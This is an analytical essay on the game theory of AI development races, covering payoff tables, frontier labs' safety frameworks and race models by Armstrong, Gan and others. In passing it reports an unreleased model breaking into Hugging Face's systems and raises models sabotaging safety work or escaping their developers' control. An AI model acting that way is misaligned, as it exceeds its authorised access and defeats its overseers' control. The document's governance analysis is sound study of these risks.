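# How one AI developer's decision rules affect the outcome of an AI race

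## Individual choices and collective results in a race

The companies that build the most capable AI systems decide largely for themselves when to train a new model, when to release it and when to hold back. A *decision tool* is any rule or framework that one of these developers uses to make such decisions. The main example is the *safety framework*, a published policy that ties named levels of model capability to required safeguards, but a private weighing of benefits and drawbacks before a launch also counts. Each tool governs only one company, while an AI race involves several companies that share much of the danger.

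Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that its safeguards are inadequate for the model's capabilities. Under its own framework, the developer has to wait six months. Two rivals with models about as strong carry on, either because their rules are looser or because they interpret their test results differently. If a rival's system then causes a catastrophe, the developer that waited suffers along with everyone else, and it has also lost customers and perhaps fallen behind. Its caution may have made the world safer, or it may have done little except change which company was ahead when the accident happened.

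People in the industry describe their own position in much the same way. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing it together. The signatories include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, all of whom have considerable influence over how fast their own company moves. They describe the difficulty of *unilateral restraint*, which means slowing down or adding safeguards without assurance that rivals will do the same.

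### The part of the danger that falls on others

Economists call harm that one party's choice imposes on others an *externality*. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies this idea to AI companies as a *hazard externality*. A company that speeds up gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the added hazard.

In a toy example, two developers each have a business worth 100. Either can earn an extra 1.5 by hurrying, but this adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would destroy both businesses. When one developer hurries, it and its rival each face an expected loss of 1. Both developers hurry because each weighs the 1.5 only against its own loss of 1. Each then gains 1.5 but has an expected loss of 2, so both are worse off by 0.5 than if neither had hurried.

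Both developers calculated correctly. Social scientists call this a collective action problem. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued early on, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, that competitive pressure could create one between AI companies and lead them to underinvest in safety.

The payoffs below include only the developers' gains and losses, so an outcome that suits both developers can still be bad for everyone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between a developer's costs and society's costs as a market failure, with the weakest incentives for safety where harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

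### Two payoff tables

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A developer's *best response* is the choice that serves it best, given what its rivals do. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which each is a best response to the others, so no developer can gain by changing its choice alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for every developer in it.

Two developers each choose once between being careful and racing, without seeing the other's choice. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both are careful and 2 if both race. A careful developer whose rival races gets 1, since it gives up the lead and is still exposed to the rival's accidents. The outcome of the game depends on the remaining payoff, which is what a developer gets for racing against a careful rival. Each cell lists the developer's payoff first and the rival's second.

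In Table A, racing against a careful rival pays 4.

| Table A | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Developer races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In Table B, racing yields only 2.5. The racer still takes the lead, but it also fears that its own rushed system will fail and that it will lose what it gained.

| Table B | Rival is careful | Rival races |
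|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **Developer races** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Table A is a *prisoner's dilemma*. If the developer is careful, the rival gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If the developer races, the rival gets 2 by racing and 1 by being careful. Racing is the rival's best response either way, and the same is true for the developer, so the only equilibrium is for both to race, although both would prefer the outcome where both are careful and get 3 each. If a framework commits the developer to caution, the developer's payoff drops from 2 to 1, the rival's rises from 2 to 4, and the rival keeps racing.

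The caution can still have value, because the tables list what the developers get and not the total danger. If each racer adds its own danger, having one fewer racer reduces the total. If the danger depends mostly on whoever is fastest, the reduction may be close to zero. In Table A, any added safety comes from the careful developer's own conduct, not from its rival's.

Table B is an *assurance game*, also known as a stag hunt. Against a careful developer the rival now does better by being careful too (3 against 2.5), while against a racing one it still does better by racing (2 against 1). There are two equilibria, one with both careful and one with both racing, and which of them comes about depends on what each developer expects of the other. Let q be the probability, in the rival's eyes, that the developer will be careful. The rival's expected payoffs are then:

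- from being careful: 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q
- from racing: 2.5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 0.5q

Caution is at least as good as racing when 1 + 2q ≥ 2 + 0.5q, which works out to q ≥ 2/3.

So news about one developer can change another's choice. A rival that puts the chance of the developer being cautious at 50 percent expects 2 from caution and 2.25 from racing, so it races. If a safety framework that it takes seriously raises its estimate to 80 percent, the figures become 2.6 and 2.4, and it holds back. In Table A, the same news would not change the rival's choice. Caution yields 1 + 2q and racing yields 2 + 2q, so a higher q raises both expected payoffs equally and racing stays ahead by 1.

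The rival has to believe the news, though, and it has reason to doubt it. A developer that secretly intends to race also gains if its rival holds back, getting 2.5 instead of 2 in Table B and 4 instead of 2 in Table A. Honest and dishonest developers would therefore both announce caution, so an announcement changes q only if a dishonest developer would lose something by making it or if somebody can check it.

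*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls the two motives for racing *greed* and *fear*. Greed is what a player gains by racing against a careful opponent instead of matching its care, and fear is what a player loses by being careful against a racer instead of racing too. Fear is 1 in both tables, while greed is 1 in Table A and minus 0.5 in Table B. Without fear, a developer in Table B has no reason to race, but one in Table A still has greed.

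The two-thirds threshold depends on payoffs chosen for convenience. If the payoff for racing against a careful rival were 2.9 instead of 2.5, the game would still be an assurance game, but the rival would need to be about 91 percent sure of the developer's caution, and in practice the game might be hard to distinguish from Table A. Raising the payoff for being careful alone from 1 to 1.5 in Table B lowers the threshold to 50 percent. Adding competitors raises it. If a single racer is enough to spoil caution for everyone, a developer with two independent rivals has to be about 82 percent sure of each, and a developer with four has to be about 90 percent sure of each.

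What would help is different in the two cases. Table B needs assurance, meaning good grounds for each developer to believe that the others are holding back. Table A needs changed payoffs or enforcement. Since racing is ahead by 1 in both columns of Table A, any penalty on racing larger than 1 makes caution the best response whatever the rival does. A weaker measure, one that only brought the payoff of racing against a careful rival down from 4 to 2.5, would turn Table A into Table B, and the developers would then still need assurance. (Both tables describe a single choice. When the same developers meet again and again, the prospect of retaliation can support caution even with the payoffs of Table A, which is the idea behind conditional pledges.)

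### Which table fits AI development

Researchers disagree about this mostly because they assign different values to the same few quantities. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) sets out these quantities most plainly, for two countries rather than two companies. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can stand in for human thinking on most tasks. Each country develops it at a normal or an accelerated pace. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of developing it first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Arriving first is worth A and arriving second is worth B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk. Before subtracting c, a country that accelerates alone has an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain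 exceeds c and an assurance game if it is less than c.

Suppose the prize gap A − B is 10 and the slower country has a 30 percent chance of arriving first. The gain from accelerating alone is then 2. A shared cost of 1 puts the countries in Table A, and a shared cost of 3 puts them in Table B. The two cases need to differ only in how much the players think they stand to lose, and the technology and the rivalry can be the same in both. In either case, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, because in this model one accelerating country is enough to cause the whole shared cost.

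*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms race once enough of them compete, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

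The case for Table B depends on how bad the accident would be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares building superhuman AI with not building it, and sets the value of nobody building it at zero. Building alone has a positive expected value only if the probability of doom is below W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10 percent, and above it the game is a stag hunt. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. One commenter objected that winning might let an individual leader live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age, which would make W very large and raise the threshold. The essay's author replied that most government decision-makers do not think this way but that heads of AI companies might. If they do,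 the case for Table B is weaker, because they are the ones who run the decision tools.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also argue against modelling the race as a prisoner's dilemma, mainly with states in mind. They begin with the payoffs they attribute to supporters of racing, which have the same order as Table A: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint against a racer. They then lower mutual racing to 1, because they think it is more dangerous than supporters admit, and racing alone to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. However, racing is still never worse than restraint under these payoffs. Both give 3 against a restrained rival, while against a racer, racing gives 1 and restraint gives 0. A player with any doubt that its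 rival will show restraint should therefore still race. The revised payoffs are on the border between the two tables, and moving them into Table B would require some further benefit from cooperation, which the paper also argues for.

Some models fit neither table. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each per round, and two safe players earn 1 each. Game theorists call this order of payoffs *Deadlock*. Both players would rather race together than be safe together, so there is no dilemma within a round. A dilemma appears only over the whole game, because the risk that unsafe players build up can wipe out their earnings. When the maximum risk is above about 13 percent, two safe players earn more in total than two unsafe ones. In the model of *To regulate or not* (2019), private and common interests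 also conflict only under specific conditions, and in some long races more risk-taking would raise social welfare.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show how the same two firms can face several of these situations as the danger grows. In their model, safety advances at a fixed rate, and both firms face a hazard once the leading firm's capability exceeds the level of safety. When the hazard is low, both firms earn more if they both race than if they both keep pace with safety, so they race. When the hazard is intermediate, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, as in Table B. When the hazard is high, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader does better by holding back for a while, even if its rival never does.

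Which table applies is therefore an empirical question that depends on how much a developer gains by being first, how likely an accident is, how much of the loss the racer would bear, and what the people in charge believe about each of these. Those beliefs may differ between developers. Suppose one developer sees the payoffs of Table B while its rival, more confident in its own safeguards, sees those of Table A. The rival will race whatever the first developer does. If the first developer understands this, it does best to race as well, since a payoff of 2 is better than 1. A developer therefore needs assurance about how its rival weighs the prize against the danger, as well as about whether the rival will keep its word.

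## What developers' own decision rules say about rivals

A developer can start to learn how a rival weighs the prize of winning the race against the danger by reading what the rival has published. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each described how they decide whether a new model is safe enough and what they may do if a competitor is less careful.

### From the test to the decision

Under a safety framework, the developer tests a model for a dangerous ability, compares the result with a threshold, puts in place the safeguards the threshold requires, and then decides whether to go ahead. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect that July, covers models that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage.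 For these models, Anthropic promises to block dangerous requests with filters, exempt only trusted users, reward outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protect the model against theft.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger the company tracks. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. It then began monitoring all use of Astra with software tools and kept many training and testing jobs on hold until they met a stricter security standard, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, the company wrote, Astra can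 find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The first two steps leave a lot of room for judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Outsiders can reach a different answer from the same rule. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), quoted a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI and the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog, who both thought the model had met the Critical threshold. Two companies with identical frameworks could therefore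 easily disagree about whether to stop.

Insiders also make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide together. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Outside reviewers can publicly criticise Anthropic's risk assessment, but they cannot block a launch. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision.

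The companies can also rewrite the rules. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The first was a complete rewrite, and most of the later changes were small. A rival that reads a framework learns what the company currently intends, but gets little assurance that this won't change.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

From 2023 until early 2026, Anthropic's policy contained what many readers took to be a promise to stop. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it was scaling up faster than it could follow the necessary safety procedures. As quoted, this requirement did not depend on what rivals did.

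Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) dropped the promise. The company gives the collective action problem as its reason. It argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society, and that if one paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

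The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, for models that could replace a rare specialist in designing new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as its present ones to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry as a whole adopt safeguards that would stop even well-funded attackers, which would probably mean security that could withstand most operations by the world's leading hacking organisations. Anthropic says it cannot commit to its recommendations for the industry unilaterally.

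Its promises to delay a model now depend on where its competitors stand.

| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed the competitors' safety, and to delay until it does |
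| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A less careful competitor is close behind or ahead | No promise to delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Doubling means that two years of progress happen in one. If effective computing power, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold in a year of doubled progress. Below that level, the first two promises don't apply and Anthropic's own plan does.

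The last row describes the race as most people imagine it, and the situation of the cautious company in the opening example. Anthropic remains free to pause in that situation, as it made explicit in April 2026. That November, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which its chief executive called proactive, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But a rival cannot count on such a pause.

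The standard of evidence limits the promises further. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors near the threshold and is 90 percent sure that each one is safe, independently of the others. The chance that all four are safe is then only about 66 percent, which is hardly "strong evidence". A single company that keeps its safety work secret could prevent the second promise from ever taking effect.

People who follow the company disagree about how much it gave up. Karnofsky (2026), who had pushed for the change inside Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers did not adopt similar commitments, though he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post replied that Anthropic could have made its pledge conditional on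 other developers from the start, and that going from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a "massive" change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old promises, and that breaking them made it harder for companies to coordinate later with each other and with governments.

Mowshowitz's objection is the most relevant one for a race. In Table B, withdrawing a pledge lowers the rival's estimate of the chance that the developer will be careful. It may also make rivals give less weight to the next pledge, whoever makes it. But if the company would have abandoned the pledge under pressure, the pledge had raised the rival's estimate on false grounds, and Mowshowitz himself thanked Anthropic for admitting the change in advance.

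The old rule also had a defect unrelated to trust, which was that it discouraged Anthropic from declaring that it had crossed a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, describes this incentive, which arose because crossing a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Because the tests now require so much judgement, the incentive could determine their result.

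### OpenAI's adjustment clause and Google DeepMind's reservation

OpenAI's rule, by contrast, keeps its safeguards in force unless a rival's conduct gives it grounds to relax them. OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework itself requires OpenAI to first confirm rigorously that the rival has done this. OpenAI must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

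The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it only stops OpenAI from matching or falling below a rival's safeguards. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless newcomer at 3, the condition would allow OpenAI to drop to 4. A third company with the same clause could do the same, and both would still be more careful than the newcomer. The main protection is then the condition about overall risk, and its strength depends on what "meaningfully" means.

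The two companies' rules also have different defaults when nobody knows what rivals are doing. OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place unless it has proof that a rival is careless. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it has proof that it is ahead or that its rivals are careful, so without such proof it isn't bound to delay. Developers usually seem to lack this knowledge about rivals. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI described itself as making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

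OpenAI has been revising its framework since the summer of 2026. Axios reported the rewrite in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current text. The post did not mention the adjustment clause or competitors' safeguards. On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It was still working on the framework that would make this a rule. If the new framework covers training as thoroughly as release, the clause on rivals will matter more, because a company loses more of its lead by pausing training than by delaying a launch.

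Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is less specific than either. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework identifies safeguards whose value to society falls sharply unless developers adopt them widely. It presents these as recommendations for the industry, and adds that Google DeepMind's own adoption of the framework's procedures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. For example, if three laboratories have equally dangerous models and only one guards its model well, a thief will simply go to another. The guarded laboratory's spending on security then protects its own business but does little for the public. The reservation is reasonable for such safeguards, but the framework doesn't attach conditions to it like OpenAI's, so an outsider would find it hard to tell when the laboratory had begun to rely on it.

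### "The danger exists anyway"

OpenAI's clause rests on the argument that if a rival's model already exposes the world to some harm, a second model with similar abilities poses little marginal risk, meaning that it adds little to the existing danger. Anthropic allows for the same reasoning but makes it harder to use. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic must also explain how its models compare with competitors', what the benefits of continuing are, and what it has done to press for regulation. It has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal risk is small.

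The argument is strongest for misuse, because a terrorist who can get help from one badly guarded model gains little from access to a second. It is much weaker where the danger comes from the AI system itself. If each company's most advanced model might sabotage its developer's safety work or escape the developer's control, then each new model adds a separate danger, even when similar models already exist.

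In an example where the risks do add up, three developers follow the same rule: a release may raise the existing risk of catastrophe by at most 2 percentage points. The risk starts at 1 percent.

| | Risk before release | Added | Risk after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 1% | 2 points | 3% |
| Second developer | 3% | 2 points | 5% |
| Third developer | 5% | 2 points | 7% |

One round of releases has brought the risk to 7 percent, and every developer has obeyed its rule. A second round on the same terms would bring it to 13 percent, again without breaking any rule, because each rule limits only the increase over the risk after the previous release. A 3 percent limit on the total risk would have stopped the second and third releases, but a company that adopted this limit alone could keep only its own model off the market. If only the third developer adopted it, the risk would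 be 5 percent at the end of the round.

A rule that measures added risk in proportion to existing risk permits larger additions as the risk grows. Suppose three developers each raise the risk by one fifth in every round because they consider an increase of that size too small to matter. If the risk starts at 1 percent, it reaches only about 1.7 percent after one round but over 15 percent after five. The last release alone adds about 2.6 percentage points, more than twice the entire initial risk, yet its developer could still truthfully describe it as an increase of one fifth.

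Misuse risks from different models overlap, so if each developer counts only the risk its own model adds, most of the total can go uncounted. Suppose either of two models would create a 5 percent risk of catastrophe if released alone, and both together would create a 5.5 percent risk. Each developer expects the other to release and correctly calculates that its own model adds half a percentage point. Those two calculations add up to 1 point. Neither company counts the other 4.5 points, although the two could avoid them by both holding back. Anthropic's definition of the argument refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but a rival's risk that one company can't prevent alone may be avoidable if both act together.

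### What refusing to adjust would achieve

Defenders of these clauses reply that going without them may be worse, because a developer that keeps to a strict limit while its rivals do not could fall behind and lose its influence over how the most capable systems develop. Anthropic warns that responsible developers would then lose their ability to do safety research and to advance the public benefit. Its chief executive makes the positive case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy a careful company's methods, partly because the company attracts the best recruits.

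Whether the reply succeeds depends on how much the third developer's presence lowers the risk its rivals add. If the developer stays out, the risk after one round is 5 percent instead of 7. Staying in is safer only if its presence lowers the rivals' combined contribution by more than the 2 points it adds itself. If its research and example reduce each rival's addition from 2 points to 1, the total is 5 percent whether it stays or leaves. The total is also the same either way, at 7 percent, if its departure leads each rival to add 3 points instead of 2, perhaps because they take over its customers and hurry to serve them.

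Amodei concedes that his strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If the careful developer's presence makes each rival add an extra half point, staying in the race leads to 8 percent. The spread of frameworks from one company to others is some evidence of influence, but a company can copy a rival's document without taking any less risk. Anthropic wrote in its policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones take over, "has not yet arisen". The reply is therefore a forecast by a company with a commercial interest in the conclusion. The forecast may still be right, but that interest is a good reason to have someone outside the company check the numbers.

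### How outsiders grade the frameworks

In most cases there are few numbers to check. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), SaferAI, a French organisation that works on AI risk management, graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 52 percent, so a good part of the shortfall came from companies not doing what a competitor already did.

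The researchers found that almost none of the companies stated in figures how much risk they would accept or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. Both gaps bear directly on the race. The rule in the worked example, with its limit of 2 percentage points, is therefore more precise than most real ones. A developer that has never put a figure on acceptable risk can add a little more risk many times without reaching a point at which its own rules require it to stop.

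The grades predate Anthropic's rewrite, and they measure the quality of written policies rather than the safety of the companies, so a cautious company can still get a low grade. But rivals often have little else to go on, and a policy without figures or stopping points gives them little reason to expect restraint.

Most of these rules also focus more on dangerous models than on how fast a company moves from one model to the next. Anthropic has begun to treat speed as a separate question. Its October roadmap includes a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

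## Why rivals race faster than they would choose together

Developers' frameworks mostly don't specify how fast a company should move, so competition strongly influences the pace. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early model of this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), and later researchers have extended it.

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams do not mind who wins,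 and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

If two teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability, with μ = 1 and e = 1, and both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. A team that lowers its safety to 0.8 raises its chance of winning to 68 percent and its expected payoff to about 0.54, while its rival's payoff drops to 0.32. The rival then has reason to cut its own safety, which gives the first team reason to cut further. They stop at s = 0.5, where the added danger from a further cut would cancel out the better chance of winning. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, half of what it would be if both had stayed completely safe.

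With n teams, the equilibrium safety level s in this case is μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss and solving for s gives the formula.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

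Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
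| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 40% | 50% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

Enmity never lowers the risk in this model. A high μ does, because skill then matters more than corner-cutting, so a team gains little by being careless. Extra teams usually raise the risk, except in the last two rows, where each team knows only its own capability and going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. There, only weak teams take large risks, and with five teams the winner is rarely weak.

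Surprisingly, it is never more dangerous for teams to know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, than to have private or full information. When all capabilities are public, the leading team can see how closely the second team is following and chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90 percent. Full information is safer than private information when both enmity and μ are low, but which is worse in other cases depends on the other numbers.

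This is awkward for safety frameworks, since testing models and publishing the results shows rivals how close the race is. But the teams in this model choose only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can watch each other and change speed at any time, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and his co-authors themselves noted that secrecy can hinder trust.

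Another assumption is that a disaster hits all firms equally. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) points out that a payoff of zero for everyone implies this. If a disaster fell mainly on the firm that caused it, that firm's rivals would have less to fear from its carelessness, and the firm would have more reason to be careful relative to them.

### A model of speed

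That model leaves out how long development takes. In a single-author preprint from November 2026, Gan models the speed of development directly. His model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Three identical developers each divide their computing power between serving customers, making models more capable, and safety research. Safety research always gets 5 percent. Each developer picks a *research share*, the fraction that goes to making models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. It keeps the same research share for the whole period.

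Computing power doubles every six months, and AI increasingly helps with the research, so progress speeds up towards the end. With a research share of 50 percent, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and half of the progress happens in about the last 3 months. Halving the research share to 25 percent lengthens the period only to about 22 months, because the slower developer has more computing power by the time it reaches the later stages.

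The danger comes from using a capable model, which adds risk every month, and from training a stronger one with still unknown properties, which adds risk with every step forward. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. One year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. Slowing down therefore lengthens the exposure to each model, but it also gives developers more safety knowledge by the time they reach each stage. In Gan's main case, the added knowledge lowers the risk more than the longer exposure raises it.

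A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys the value of all three. Without a catastrophe, each developer has a business, and one also wins a commercial prize. Arriving early improves the chance of winning that prize, from one third to 55 percent for a developer that arrives a year ahead of two level rivals.

### The price of a month's delay

Whether a developer should accept one more month of delay depends on how much danger the month removes. The total hazard is each month's rate of danger, added up over the takeoff period. A small hazard, such as 1 percent, is about the same as a probability of that size. Let V be the reduction in total hazard if all three developers arrive a month later. If only one developer delays, the total falls by a third of V, since each developer's systems account for a third of the danger.

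The month also costs that developer in two ways. Money that arrives later is worth less, and Gan puts this loss at 0.25 percent a month. The developer's chance of winning the prize also drops by about 1.7 percentage points. Because the prize is worth three times as much as the developer's business without the prize, that drop costs it about 2.5 percent of its total expected value. The two costs total 2.75 percent. A third of V has to be at least that much, so V has to be at least 8.25 percent.

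In general, a racing developer accepts the month only if V is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate, κ the strength with which the market rewards a month's head start, and π the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this hurdle has three parts:

- 0.25 percent for discounting
- 0.50 percent for the hazard externality, because the developer ignores the safety that its delay gives its two rivals
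- 7.5 percent for the contest over the prize (0.075 × 2 × 0.5)

The sum is 8.25 percent, which Gan rounds to 8.3. Under a *common rule*, a limit that binds every developer, all three arrive a month later, so nobody's chance of winning changes, and all three benefit from the whole reduction in hazard. The month is then worth accepting if V is at least r, which is 0.25 percent. The three developers would therefore accept a delay that removes 5 percent of hazard under a common rule, but turn it down if each decided separately.

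In the main case V rises with the research share, so a high hurdle goes with fast research and a low one with slow research. These are the results:

| How the developers choose | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each races for itself | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each races, but counts all the danger its own research adds to the industry | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
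| Each chooses for itself, but speed has no effect on who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| All follow the best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| All follow the best common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Racing at 50 percent requires both the contest and the hazard externality. A developer that counts only a third of the danger it adds will accept a private loss, such as a worse chance at the prize, only if that removes three times as much danger as would otherwise be needed. The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest therefore depends on the order in which the two factors are removed. Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39 percent if it is done second.

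### What Gan assumed and what he found

The first row of the table is an input to the model. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumed the research share of 50 percent and then set κ so that racing developers would choose it. Given these assumptions, the model estimates how much slower the same developers would go under a common rule. It gives no evidence that developers really race this fast or that racing is this dangerous.

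The common rule in the fourth row nearly halts capability research. The model's only penalty for waiting is a discount rate of 3 percent a year. It leaves out what the public loses by getting useful AI later, as well as the losses a catastrophe would cause outside the industry. Limiting the delay to a year leaves a 47 percent probability of catastrophe, so waiting several years provides much of the benefit in this example.

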